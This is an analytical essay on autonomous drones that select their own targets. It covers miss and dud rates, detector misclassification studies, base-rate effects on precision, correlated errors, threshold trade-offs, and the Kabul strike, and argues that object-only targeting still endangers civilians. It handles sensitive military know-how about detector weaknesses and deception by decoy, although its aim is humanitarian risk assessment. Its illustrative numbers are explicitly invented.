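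The legal test of proportionality weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, so it depends on an estimate of who will be near the target. If a drone picks its own truck to strike, the estimate has to cover everywhere the drone might find one.

### Misses, interception, jamming and duds

All of this assumes that the drone explodes at the target. A miss moves the hazard circle, and the harm then depends on how many people are inside it. In the invented example, a drone that misses a truck on an empty road and comes down in a nearby crowd raises the expected number of injured from 0.035 to 35. A drone that misses the petrol station and lands in a field lowers the expected number, but a city has few empty places where a drone could land.

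Weapons engineers measure scatter by the circular error probable, the radius of a circle that contains half the impacts. Under the usual assumptions, about 94 percent of impacts fall within twice that radius. GICHD lists a circular error probable of 5 metres for one satellite-guided bomb. If someone jams the satellite signal after release, the radius rises to 30 metres and the circle's area becomes 36 times as large.

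A figure like that can leave out rare but very large errors. Laser-guided bombs of the same size reportedly hit their targets 88 percent of the time in the 1991 Gulf War, but smoke, dust or cloud could disrupt the guidance, and a bomb might then land hundreds of metres away. Smoke can also hide a truck from a drone that steers by camera. Reports on autonomous drones in Ukraine give no comparable error figures.

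Interception also changes where drones explode. Russia launched 656 long-range drones in one night in June 2026, and the authorities reported that 33 struck targets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). Most of the other 623 must have come down elsewhere, some perhaps with their charge still aboard. Shooting them down almost certainly saved lives, but an intercepted drone may land far from anything its sensors recognised as a target.

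Defenders sometimes have to intercept drones close to the people they are protecting. ABC Color's *Ante el aumento de ataques contra civiles, Ucrania crea una policía "antidrones"* (2026) describes Ukrainian police units that accompany farmers and repair workers and try to stop approaching drones. Danielle Bell, head of the UN human rights monitoring mission in Ukraine, called the results mixed and said that two officers had recently been injured in this work.

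Jamming the radio link can make a piloted drone crash short of its target or fly on with nobody steering. Bell says jamming is becoming less effective because more drones trail a fibre-optic cable. A drone that chooses its own target doesn't need a control link, so losing the link should cause fewer crashes. Autonomy doesn't prevent crashes with other causes, such as the wall in Zaporizhzhia, and a jammer can still disrupt satellite navigation if the drone relies on it.

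Duds, which hit something and do not explode, remain dangerous. Some of the Russian drones that investigators examined were duds, Tu.no reports. Someone could find one in a field or on a roof weeks later with its charge still live, and the limit on what the drone could target would no longer protect them. The reports do not give the number of these drones that failed to explode, so it is hard to judge how much duds add to the total harm.

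### Whether small drones are safer than artillery and bombs

The alternatives to small drones are often worse. The ICRC gives three reasons why explosive weapons affect a wide area: a large radius of destruction, inaccurate delivery, and many munitions used at once. One small drone that hits its target avoids all three. But an accurate weapon can still destroy more than its target if its charge is large. In April 2003, a guided bomb aimed at one man's house in Basra, Iraq, also destroyed the houses on either side and killed 17 people. A 3-kilogram charge would have been very unlikely to do that.

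To show the size of the advantage, the table below uses GICHD's list of distances at which an explosion would leave one soldier in ten unable to keep fighting. The list doesn't include drones, so the table uses the 120 mm mortar round, which has a charge of similar size. The distance for that round is 100 metres, much longer than the invented 15 metres because it is based on a lower risk and allows for inaccurate fire.

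| Larger weapon | Distance for a one-in-ten risk | Area compared with the stand-in | Small strikes needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell (152 or 155 mm) | 125 m | 1.6 times | 2 |
| Artillery rocket (122 mm) | 150 m | 2.3 times | 3 |
| Aircraft bomb (about 230 kg) | 250 m | 6.3 times | 7 |

If the same number of people stand around each target, one extra drone strike cancels the drone's advantage over a single shell, and six extra strikes cancel its advantage over a bomb. These numbers are rough. A good drone is more accurate than a mortar, so its true distance is probably shorter and it could make more strikes before losing its advantage. Under the cube-root rule, which covers only pressure, the drone breaks even with the bomb at nearly ten strikes.

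Comparing single munitions understates the drone's advantage over artillery, though, because gunners seldom hit a single truck with their first shell. If they need 20 shells (again an invented number), the drone's user could make about 31 strikes before endangering as much ground. The case for small drones is strong against unguided artillery but much weaker against a guided bomb that needs only one attempt. If only one drone in five hits its target and the others explode nearby, most of the advantage over the bomb is gone.

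The number of strikes may also grow because drones are cheap. An army that would not use a guided bomb on one delivery truck may well send a drone after it, and that drone strike should then be compared with no attack at all. The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives UN figures of 418 civilians killed and 2,437 injured by short-range drones in the first half of 2026, up from 218 and 1,511 a year earlier. Deaths nearly doubled, although nothing suggests that the drones' charges had become larger.

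Those numbers do not show that small drones are worse per strike. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that in February 2026 short-range drones killed 52 civilians near the front and injured 222, while aerial bombs killed 40 and injured 107. About 19 percent of the drones' victims died, against 27 percent of the bombs' victims. This fits the idea that smaller charges are less deadly, but the share varies widely from month to month. For May, UN Ukraine reports that short-range drones killed 64 civilians and injured 539, so under 11 percent of the victims died.

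The UN totals also include people whom pilots may have attacked on purpose, and those deaths have little to do with the size of the explosion. Broader counts are even less useful. The charity HI attributes 67 percent of incidents that harmed civilians to air-launched weapons, which include both small drones and aircraft bombs. Comparing the risk to bystanders would require knowing how many drones and bombs were used against vehicles and how many people outside those vehicles each type of weapon hurt.

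## Deaths from misclassification

No recorded attack by a drone that selected its own target is a confirmed case of a detector mistaking one kind of object for another, so most of the evidence on how often detectors make these errors comes from tests on stored images. However, in 2003 Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft that their software had classified as missiles.

Only some misclassifications endanger people. If a detector labels a tank as a car, the drone does not attack a real target, which disadvantages the attacker but hurts nobody. A false positive, in which the detector labels some other object as a target, can kill people. The harm depends on the object, from possibly none if the drone attacks a heap of scrap to many passengers who may die if it attacks a bus.

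### Kinds of detector error

Software most often confuses things that look alike. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) reports a test on 3,805 sightings of civilian vehicles. The software labelled 45 of 1,416 passenger cars and 12 of 217 pickups as SUVs, but it labelled no cars, SUVs, pickups or minivans as commercial trucks. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) reports that software often confused different kinds of truck. It also reports that software mistook semi-trailers for trucks, because a picture of a trailer usually includes the truck pulling it.

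This evidence suggests that a detector will seldom mistake a family car for a tank. The risk is mainly to people whose vehicles resemble the target, such as drivers of civilian trucks when the target class is "military truck". Armies also buy ordinary commercial trucks, which may be indistinguishable from civilian ones in the image.

A detector can also mistake something such as a shadow or the corner of a roof for a vehicle, and the drone then explodes at a spot that nobody chose.

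The background affects how software labels real vehicles too. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this with radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya blanked out a square around the vehicle in every image, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still identified the correct type 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. A network given only the position of the blank square managed 5.2 percent, so the position revealed little about the type. Images of the same vehicle type evidently had similar surroundings, and the network had learned to recognize them.

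The background helps a network classify objects only while the surroundings stay the same. Shaya trained another network on radar images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8 percent on further images from those scenes but 22.8 percent on images from a factory, a town and a wood. Hiding the background raised the lower score to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading the network in new places. If most military trucks in a drone's training images stood on mud tracks and most civilian ones on tarmac, the drone might classify a farmer's truck on a mud track as military. Shaya's results do not prove that this happens with a drone's camera, but training images from any sensor can have the same flaw.

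A detector can also misclassify objects that belong to none of its classes. Suppose the classes are "tank", "truck" and "car", and a combine harvester comes into view. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among their classes, so the harvester might get 0.93 for "tank" because it looks even less like a truck or a car. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that such a score measures which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits well.

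They tested this with photographs of aircraft, using 50 types that the software had been trained to recognize and 50 that it had not. Among the unfamiliar aircraft that scored at least 0.9 for some known type, an ordinary threshold accepted 86.9 percent as that type. With weaker image-recognition software, the share was 48.4 percent, though that software was much worse at naming the known types. Better software can therefore assign higher confidence to wrong identifications of unfamiliar objects. The photographs did not show military vehicles, and the figures for a drone's detector could be quite different.

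Misclassification may also depend on which classes the training images cover best. Shaya trained a network on images that included a certain angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. When the nearest training angle for those few was 45 degrees away, the network recognised them 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent for a network trained without the missing angle for any type. The first network classified most images of those few as types that its training images covered better. By analogy, a detector trained on thousands of aerial pictures of military trucks and few of civilian ones could classify civilian trucks as military.

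Some public datasets include only military classes. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025), for example, describes a benchmark with three such classes, built from war footage. That is reasonable for the benchmark's purpose, which was to test whether software can follow a vehicle from frame to frame, but it can't be used to test how the software would treat a civilian vehicle such as a grocery van.

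### When conditions differ from the training images

Detectors are less accurate in conditions that their training images did not cover, and a new viewing angle alone can make a large difference. Shaya tested networks that identify vehicles in radar images. Those trained at a single angle recognised 83 to 89 percent of vehicles at that angle. Across all the training sets in the study, average accuracy was 57 percent at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. A drone's angle to a truck changes as it approaches, so its detector could label the truck correctly at a distance and wrongly closer in. Accuracy may fall less with camera images, because changes in angle affect them differently.

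Weather also makes classification less accurate. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested image-recognition software on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, obscured by increasing amounts of artificial snow, rain and other obstructions. Fine specks reduced accuracy more than large solid obstructions did. At about 80 percent coverage, one model lost 60.2 percentage points of accuracy to rain but only 21.6 to broad vertical bars. The software could often recognise a tank from its visible half, much as a person can, but it performed poorly when small gaps were spread all over the picture.

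Extra training on military vehicles raised another model's accuracy on clean pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but its robustness to snow fell from 54.0 to 36.0 percent. Van Woerden and colleagues define this robustness as average accuracy across all levels of snow divided by accuracy without snow. Multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the training and 32 percent after it. These averages are bound to be low because they include pictures that snow covers almost entirely. Still, the training improved accuracy by 32 points on clean pictures and only about 2 points in snow, so a buyer who saw only the clean results would expect far too much of the model in snow.

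A classifier's performance can also vary widely across real footage. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on vehicles cut out of three publicly available videos from Ukraine. It scored 81 percent on one, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third, which was of low quality. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition*, which deals with civilian traffic, identifies night-time infrared images as a main source of errors.

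The mismatch grows during a long war as crews repaint their vehicles and cover them with nets or metal cages, seasons change, and civilians start to drive any vehicle that still runs. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that a system becomes less accurate as the conflict changes from what its training data shows. They offer no measurements, but the results for angle, scene and weather make the argument plausible. CSIS reports that target recognition software in Ukraine continually needs new battlefield data to stay accurate.

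People exploit the same weakness deliberately when they make decoys, which are objects built to fit the target profile. An attack on a decoy is a false positive, even though the detector responds as its training would suggest. Usually the drone is wasted and nobody is hurt, but people can die if the decoy is near a house or a road. Disguising a military truck as a civilian one can be worse, because the other side may respond by accepting less military-looking trucks as targets, which puts real civilian trucks at risk.

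### Test results on military and civilian vehicles

Armies and manufacturers rarely publish error rates for the software on their drones, so public results come mostly from research teams. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues tested publicly available detectors trained only on civilian images. The test used 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The best average precision on frames recorded from the air was 27.1 percent. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in those frames, no detector reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure.

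Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still necessary. The detector on an actual armed drone has probably been trained on some, and should do better than these did, though it is hard to say how much better. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies often adapt open-source models and train small ones on small datasets so that they run on cheap chips.

*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on military scenes, using a set of 1,700 drone images. The detector's precision ranged from 62.4 to 75.2 percent, so about 25 to 38 percent of its detections were wrong in some way. The paper also reports results for thermal, night-vision and foggy images, all made by altering ordinary photographs. A recoloured photograph contains no information about heat,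 so the thermal result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform with a thermal camera.

| Test | Images | Classes | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liezenga and colleagues | Video from military sites; the score is for the part recorded from the air | Person; vehicle (military and civilian together) | Average precision at 50% overlap | 27.1% at best |
| Shuvo and colleagues | KIIT-MiTA, drone images of military scenes | Artillery, missile, radar, rocket launcher, soldier, tank, vehicle | Mean average precision at 50% overlap | 60.3% to 70.1% |
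| Alblas and colleagues | 289 pictures cut from three videos from Ukraine | Military functions, such as truck or self-propelled artillery | Accuracy | 81%, 88% and 45% |
| van Woerden and colleagues | Clear pictures from public sources | 18 types of military vehicle | Accuracy without extra training | 31.0% to 88.5% |
| Shaya | ATRNet-STAR, radar images from above | 40 types of civilian vehicle | Accuracy | 90.8% in familiar scenes, 22.8% in new ones |

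The scores are not comparable. The tests by Alblas, van Woerden and Shaya used pictures that already contained a vehicle, so the systems only had to identify its type. Liezenga's and Shuvo's detectors had to find the objects first. The 90.8 percent in Shaya's row is probably too high, because the dataset's makers divided its images between training and testing at random. Shaya warns that random division puts nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle in both sets.

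None of these tests measured how often software mistakes a civilian truck seen from the air for a military one. Liezenga's test put both in a single "vehicle" class. The datasets that Shuvo and van Woerden used have no civilian class, and Shaya's has no military one. This error rate matters most to civilian drivers, and it can be measured. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) lists MVRSD, a dataset of overhead images with one class for civilian vehicles and four for military ones.

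### Why average precision is not the rate of wrongful attacks

Average precision combines several kinds of error, some of them harmless, and omits others that matter a great deal. An average precision of 27 percent therefore does not mean that 73 percent of attacks would hit the wrong thing.

Testers first decide which detections are correct. The detector draws a box around each object, and the detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by enough, commonly 50 percent of the area that the two boxes cover together. They then calculate two shares:

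precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all objects that were really there

Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. *DSCW-YOLO*, a paper on detecting vehicles from drones, defines average precision as precision averaged across all levels of recall. Mean average precision is the average of that figure over the classes.

A low score, however, can exaggerate the danger. The score averages results across thresholds, but a drone attacks at only one, so its errors at the others do not affect its attacks. Missed objects also lower the score, although a truck that the drone never detects is in no danger from it. Badly drawn boxes lower the score too. Liezenga and colleagues give the example of a detector that found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the box, which reduced the overlap, though a drone would presumably still have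 hit the tank.

A detector's high benchmark score can understate the risk to civilians. In Liezenga's test, a detector that labelled a bus a "vehicle" was correct, but a drone set to attack vehicles would attack the bus. A benchmark with no civilian vehicles cannot measure how often a detector would mistake them for targets.

*UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) reports an overall detection accuracy of 90.8 percent for software that monitors traffic from a drone. It defines accuracy as the share of the vehicles present that the software detected correctly, so mistaking shadows for cars would not lower the figure. An accuracy figure for a weapon is likewise hard to interpret without knowing which errors it counts.

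Precision, however carefully measured, applies only to the mix of objects in the test. If half the trucks in the test are military but only one in fifty on the road is, the same software will have much lower precision on the road.

### An invented example with military and civilian trucks

Suppose a detector flags 95 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian ones. All the numbers here are invented, and this accuracy would be very good for a small drone. If the drones pass 100 military trucks and 500 civilian ones on a road, the detector flags 95 of the military trucks and 10 of the civilian ones. Its precision, the share of flagged trucks that are military, is therefore 95 / 105, or about 90 percent.

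On a busier road with 50 civilian trucks per military truck, the drones pass 5,000 civilian trucks for every 100 military ones. The detector still flags 95 military trucks, but it now flags 100 civilian ones as well. Its precision is 95 / 195, or about 49 percent. For any number of civilian trucks per military truck,

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × civilian trucks per military truck).

The detector has the same error rates on both roads, but where non-targets greatly outnumber targets, the 2 percent of non-targets it misclassifies can outnumber the 95 percent of targets it correctly identifies.

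A drone of this kind explodes once, on the first truck it flags. If it meets trucks in random order, about 51 of every 100 attacks would hit a civilian truck on the busier road, and about 10 of every 100 on the quieter road.

Few civilians drive close to a front line, so drones there may encounter few civilian vehicles that they could mistake for military ones. Supply routes far behind the front also carry food, farm produce and people going to work. If an army tests a drone near the front and then sends it after supply trucks 100 kilometres further back, a detector with a good record may perform much worse, even though its software has not changed.

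The risk of a false alarm also grows with each civilian truck the detector sees during a flight. At the 2 percent error rate, it has a 98 percent chance of correctly ignoring any one truck. If its errors are independent, the chance that it ignores 50 in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

### Why the errors are not independent

The detector's errors are correlated because the same causes affect many trucks at once. A drone flies in one kind of light and weather, over one kind of ground, and it may pass ten trucks of the same model from the same company. If the detector misclassifies one of them, it will probably misclassify the others too.

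The videos from Ukraine show this clustering. When Alblas and colleagues sorted the pictures into groups with similar features, accuracy was 44 percent in one group, made up almost entirely of pictures from the poor video, and 79 to 100 percent in the others. The average would have badly predicted the accuracy on any one video.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of civilian trucks on nine days out of ten, and 15.5 percent on the tenth, when there is snow. The average is still 2 percent. A drone that passes 50 civilian trucks has a 22 percent chance of at least one false alarm on an ordinary day and is almost certain to have one in snow. Over all days the chance is about 30 percent, less than half of the 64 percent it would be if each truck independently had a 2 percent chance of being flagged.

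Clustering therefore doesn't always make the average flight more dangerous, but it concentrates the harm, especially when an army launches many drones with the same software. If 100 drones fly on the snowy day, practically all of them will flag a civilian truck, because their detectors share the same weakness. Human pilots make mistakes too, but when one takes a snow-covered bus for an armoured vehicle, another flying nearby may not.

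For the same reason, looking at a truck repeatedly adds less certainty than it seems to. A camera that takes 30 images a second will capture nearly the same picture of the truck each time. If the detector is wrong because the truck has an unusual load, it will probably be wrong in all 30 images. Requiring several detections in a row will not correct that kind of error, though it can remove errors that appear only briefly.

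One advantage of shared software is that developers can correct an error in every drone that has not yet flown, whereas an army has to retrain its pilots one at a time. But developers have to find the error first, and drones without a video link send back no pictures of what they attacked. The same mistake could go on for weeks before anyone on the attacking side noticed.

### What a higher threshold gains and costs

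The table shows results for four thresholds in the invented example on the busier road, where the drones pass 100 military trucks and 5,000 civilian ones. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Threshold | Military trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Precision | Chance of a false alarm in 50 civilian trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 300 | 25% | 95% |
| Medium (the original example) | 95 | 100 | 49% | 64% |
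| High | 80 | 20 | 80% | 18% |
| Very high | 50 | 3 | 94% | 3% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high spares 80 civilian trucks, but the army gives up 15 military ones. Raising it one more step spares only 17 more civilian trucks, and the army gives up another 30 military ones. No threshold is correct on technical grounds, because the choice depends on how many missed targets the army will accept to avoid one wrongful attack. The people who make that choice are not the civilian drivers at risk from it.

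An army might make up for the missed targets by sending more drones. If it doubled the number of flights at the very high threshold, the expected number of civilian trucks flagged would rise from 3 to 6, still far below the 100 at the medium threshold. Each extra drone that finds no target also has to come down somewhere, which adds to the risk from crashes.

The table assumes that mistaken detections mostly score lower than correct ones, so that a higher threshold removes them first. Results from Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt this when the object is unfamiliar. In their aircraft test, the ordinary threshold rejected 47.5 percent of familiar aircraft but accepted 86.9 percent of the high-scoring unfamiliar ones. Their own stricter method accepted only 7.1 percent of those, but it rejected 69.8 percent of familiar aircraft. With birds, the stricter method rejected 41.1 percent of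 the familiar ones and still accepted 19.8 percent of the high-scoring unfamiliar ones.

Software that can answer "unknown" can still mislabel objects. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, the software left 78 of the 1,416 passenger cars undecided and gave another 54 a wrong label. If a drone were set to hold back only when its software was undecided, that safeguard would not have applied to those 54 cars.

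### Whether software identifies targets better than a person

Defenders of autonomous targeting often argue that software does it better than a frightened, exhausted pilot with a failing video link. The CSIS study gives the most detailed public version of this argument, saying that automatic recognition reduces the effects of fatigue, stress and uneven skill, and counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye. Recognition ranges have reportedly grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

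The manufacturers and officials whom CSIS interviewed know the equipment well, and some have seen its results in combat, but the manufacturers sell it and the army has committed heavily to it. The range figures measure how far away the software can recognise or lock on to something, not how often it was right. The same study mentions trouble with camouflaged and fast-moving targets and with sensors in harsh weather. Both accounts could be true of different systems, but together they make a general claim of superiority hard to accept.

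CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. A strike counted as successful if the drone hit within a "reasonable radius" of its target, even if the target had been misidentified.

Better navigation can increase the number of wrongful attacks. Using the middle of each range, 15 percent of drones hit the selected target without the navigation software and 75 percent do with it. If 4 percent of selected targets are the wrong vehicle (an invented figure), then out of 100 drones, 0.6 would hit a wrong vehicle without the software and 3 would with it. The ratio of wrong hits to correct hits is the same in both cases, so wrongful attacks increase if the army launches as many drones as before, but not if it stops once it has destroyed a fixed number of targets.

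The comparison with a jammed pilot has a similar flaw. A pilot who loses the video feed usually can't complete the attack, and so doesn't hit a civilian vehicle by mistake. An autonomous drone in the same place continues the attack. It will hit more military vehicles than the jammed pilot, and it may hit more civilian ones too.

The argument about fatigue is stronger, because tired people miss things and jump to conclusions, and software doesn't get tired. But this supports using software to help the pilot, for instance by marking possible vehicles on the screen, at least as well as it supports removing the pilot. A tired pilot might also accept whatever the software marked, and then the markings might add little protection.

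There appears to be no published test comparing how well people and software identify targets for drones. A fair test would use the same footage for both, filmed in places and seasons absent from the software's training images and showing as many civilian vehicles as a real road has. The testers would need an independent source for what each vehicle was. Some pilots should be rested, others tired or working with video that keeps breaking up, and another group should have the software's help. The pilots and the software should both have the option not to attack.

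The results should then report the share of attacks that hit the wrong object and the share of civilian vehicles attacked, separately for each condition, because a single accuracy figure would hide the conditions in which errors are more common. Pilots should be able to circle for another look or ask a colleague whether a convoy is carrying evacuees, as they can in practice. Their video and viewing time should also be realistic, since one still picture shown for half a second would favour the software, and perfect video with unlimited time would favour the pilots.

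If the software did better than pilots in such a test, an army might use it on roads where it would never have trusted a pilot to tell the trucks apart. In the invented example, about 10 percent of the software's attacks hit civilian trucks on the quieter road, compared with 51 percent on the busier one. A tired pilot who was wrong 20 percent of the time on the quieter road would have hit fewer civilians per attack than the software did on the busier one.

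## Correctly recognised vehicles that carry protected people

Correct recognition does nothing for the people inside a truck. Press accounts of the Saker Scout as attacking objects rather than people suggest a short argument that leaves them out:

1. The drone attacks only vehicles.
2. Vehicles are not people.
3. Therefore the drone attacks no people.

### Aim and effect

The argument works if "attacks" means "selects as a target". A drone with no target class for people will not pick out someone walking across a field, which protects anyone on foot and far enough from a vehicle. If "attacks" means "hits with an explosion", the first premise is false whenever somebody is in the vehicle. The argument sounds convincing because readers can easily accept the premise in the first sense and then read the conclusion in the second.

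The conclusion therefore holds for the drone's aim but not for the effect of its attack. The drone's aim is also only what its software selects, which may differ from what the commander wants to hit. For *Deadly Drones* (2025), UN human rights monitors reviewed footage from Kherson in which pilots followed buses on their regular routes and dropped munitions through the roof ventilation windows. The pilots were very probably trying to hit the passengers. A commander who set an autonomous drone to attack buses for the same reason would also be attacking people, even though the software selected only vehicles.

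### Whether platforms are simpler targets

Lundgren and Wood accept that a weapon designed to attack only objects can be lethal, "potentially by design", because some of those objects have crews. They still hold that targeting platforms, meaning vehicles and other equipment, "greatly alters (and simplifies)" the moral and legal questions. Designers can often rely on very distinct markers to identify a type of platform, and some platforms, such as incoming missiles, have nobody aboard. Machines are also generally more reliable at identifying platforms than at judging whether a person is a combatant.

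Lundgren and Wood make this remark briefly in a paper about definitions, and say they do not mean to argue for or against any particular system. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, makes the case at more length. It argues that in a war between regular armies, telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often "a simple object recognition exercise". If the object is a tank or an ammunition depot, an army may usually attack it. The software therefore only has to recognise the object, though the attacker must still limit the danger to civilians nearby.

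Both works are right that recognising a tank is easier than judging a person's status. That status can depend on what the person is doing, how badly they are hurt and whether they have surrendered, and software is poor at assessing some of these things. A drone limited to vehicles avoids this difficulty by not assessing the people inside. Their status still matters, so someone has to estimate before launch who is likely to be inside vehicles of the chosen class.

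How hard it is to avoid harming protected people inside a correctly recognised target depends on the class of object. An incoming missile has no occupants and a tank nearly always has enemy soldiers in it, but a truck could be carrying anyone. Limiting a drone to objects therefore does not simplify the problem for trucks as it does for missiles and tanks.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* does allow for mistakes, such as an anti-tank weapon striking civilian construction vehicles because they match its target profile. It argues that such failures are fairly predictable if the system is reliable, so the blame belongs to commanders who use the weapon in the wrong place. This is a good argument when the weapon confuses similar shapes, since a commander can find out whether there are bulldozers in an area, but it is weaker when the question is who is inside the vehicle, because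 the same truck can carry shells in the morning and wounded men in the afternoon.

### Seven hard cases

In each of the cases below, assume that the detector correctly labels the object "truck" or "armoured vehicle".

| Vehicle | What a camera could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed supply vehicle | The lack of a cab; an open load | A wounded soldier under a cover |
| Crewed tank | Its shape and movement, perhaps markings | The crew and their condition |
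| Military ambulance | A red cross or similar emblem, if it is clean and faces the drone | The patients; the purpose of an unmarked ambulance |
| Fuel truck with a civilian driver | The tank, perhaps a company name | Where the fuel is going; whether the driver is a soldier |
| Armoured vehicle with a surrendering crew | A white flag; people with raised hands | An offer made by radio; crew still inside |
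| Captured army truck with evacuees | People in an open truck bed; new markings | People under canvas; who controls the truck now |
| Wrecked tank with scavengers | Burn marks; missing parts; people on top | People inside the hull |

Uncrewed vehicles suit the argument best, because destroying one hurts no one if nobody is aboard or nearby. Both armies in Ukraine use small remote-controlled vehicles to carry supplies. But they also use some of them to fetch wounded soldiers, and a drone that can recognise the vehicle would not necessarily detect a soldier lying on it. Attacking an empty parked truck is equally harmless, but from above the truck may look just like one with a driver asleep in the cab.

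The occupants of a **crewed tank** are almost certainly lawful targets. A more practical worry is that they may be on the attacker's own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone can correctly identify a tank and still kill a friendly crew.

**Military ambulances** are harder to distinguish because armies often build them on the same chassis as their trucks and personnel carriers, so "armoured vehicle" can be an accurate label for one. In some cases the emblem is the only visible difference, and it helps only if the designers have made the software look for it. Machine-readable emblems are one possible safeguard. Attacks by human pilots suggest that an emblem alone gives limited protection. Up to April 2025, the UN monitors recorded at least 29 drone attacks on ambulances and first responders in government-held Ukraine, which killed two people and injured 34. The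 monitors concluded that the pilots should have been able to recognise a marked ambulance with minimal effort.

A fuel truck supplying an army may be a military objective, but a civilian does not become a soldier by driving it. It is arguable whether drivers who deliver straight to troops in combat keep their protection from attack, but much less so for a driver filling a depot 100 kilometres back or carrying fuel for a hospital generator. All of them could be driving the same model of truck on the same road. The driver is also unlikely to survive a strike, because of the cargo.

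**A surrendering crew** may be easy to recognise. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, machines can reliably recognise people who lay down their weapons and raise their hands, and some existing autonomous platforms can do this. But a drone limited to vehicles might well lack this ability, because its designers had no need to detect people to find targets. Leaving people out of the software prevents the drone from targeting them but also from recognising their surrender.

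The software may have little time to notice a sign of surrender, such as raised hands. *Deadly Drones* gives the speed of short-range drones as sometimes over 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second. At that speed, if the camera could first make out raised hands at 150 metres (a distance chosen for illustration), the software would have a little over five seconds to recognise them and turn the drone away from the vehicle.

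Recognising that a person is protected does not help if nobody acts on it. On 8 October 2024 a 68-year-old civilian was driving home with his wife from buying vegetables in Antonivka, near Kherson, when he noticed a drone following them. He stopped the car and got out, pulled at his grey hair to show that he was old, and put up his hands, as a surrendering soldier would, to show that he was unarmed. The pilot, who was presumably watching through the drone's camera, dropped a munition on him. He survived with injuries.

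**A captured truck** would mislead even a very accurate detector. Suppose that Ukrainian soldiers capture a Russian army truck and lend it to volunteers, who use it to take villagers away from the front. The detector labels it as a Russian military truck, which is correct for the type of vehicle but not for its current use. If the villagers sit under canvas, nothing in the picture shows that they are there. Evacuation is dangerous even in vehicles that look civilian. On 25 December 2025, a short-range drone struck a car that volunteers were using for evacuations in Kostiantynivka, in eastern Ukraine. UN in Ukraine reports that the strike killed one humanitarian worker and injured two others.

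**Wrecks** are the hardest of these vehicles to justify attacking, because the attacker gains almost nothing from hitting them again and may kill people who have climbed in to take metal or parts. A burnt-out tank still has the outline of a tank. A thermal camera might show that its engine is cold, but a working tank that has been standing for hours can be cold too.

Designers could try to train software to detect an emblem, raised hands or a burnt hull, since these are visible at least some of the time. But however well the software is trained, a camera image cannot show where the fuel is going or reveal the villagers under the canvas. That information has to come from another source, such as several days of watching the road.

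### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021 the United States killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, with a missile from a piloted drone. The people responsible had correctly recognised the target as a white Toyota Corolla.

Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Corolla, a very common car in the city. They followed one for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The people watching him linked one of his stops to the Islamic State group and thought the containers he loaded into the car held explosives. The containers apparently held water. The missile struck after he had driven into the courtyard of his home, where children were near the car.

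The military at first defended the strike. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, called it a tragic mistake and said Ahmadi was unlikely to have had any connection with Islamic State. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although he thought the child had been easy to miss at the time.

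An error of class is a mistake about what kind of object something is, whereas an error of status is a mistake about whether it is lawful to attack that object or the people in it. The strike in Kabul was an error of status. Everyone involved knew the object was a car, and a good detector would also have classified it as one.

An attack can involve an error about a vehicle's class, an error about its status as a lawful target, or both. If a detector labels an enemy personnel carrier "tank", the class is wrong but the vehicle is still a lawful target. An attack on a farmer's truck is still an attack on a civilian, even if the detector correctly labels it "truck". If the detector mistakes a civilian bus for an armoured vehicle, the class error also causes a status error.

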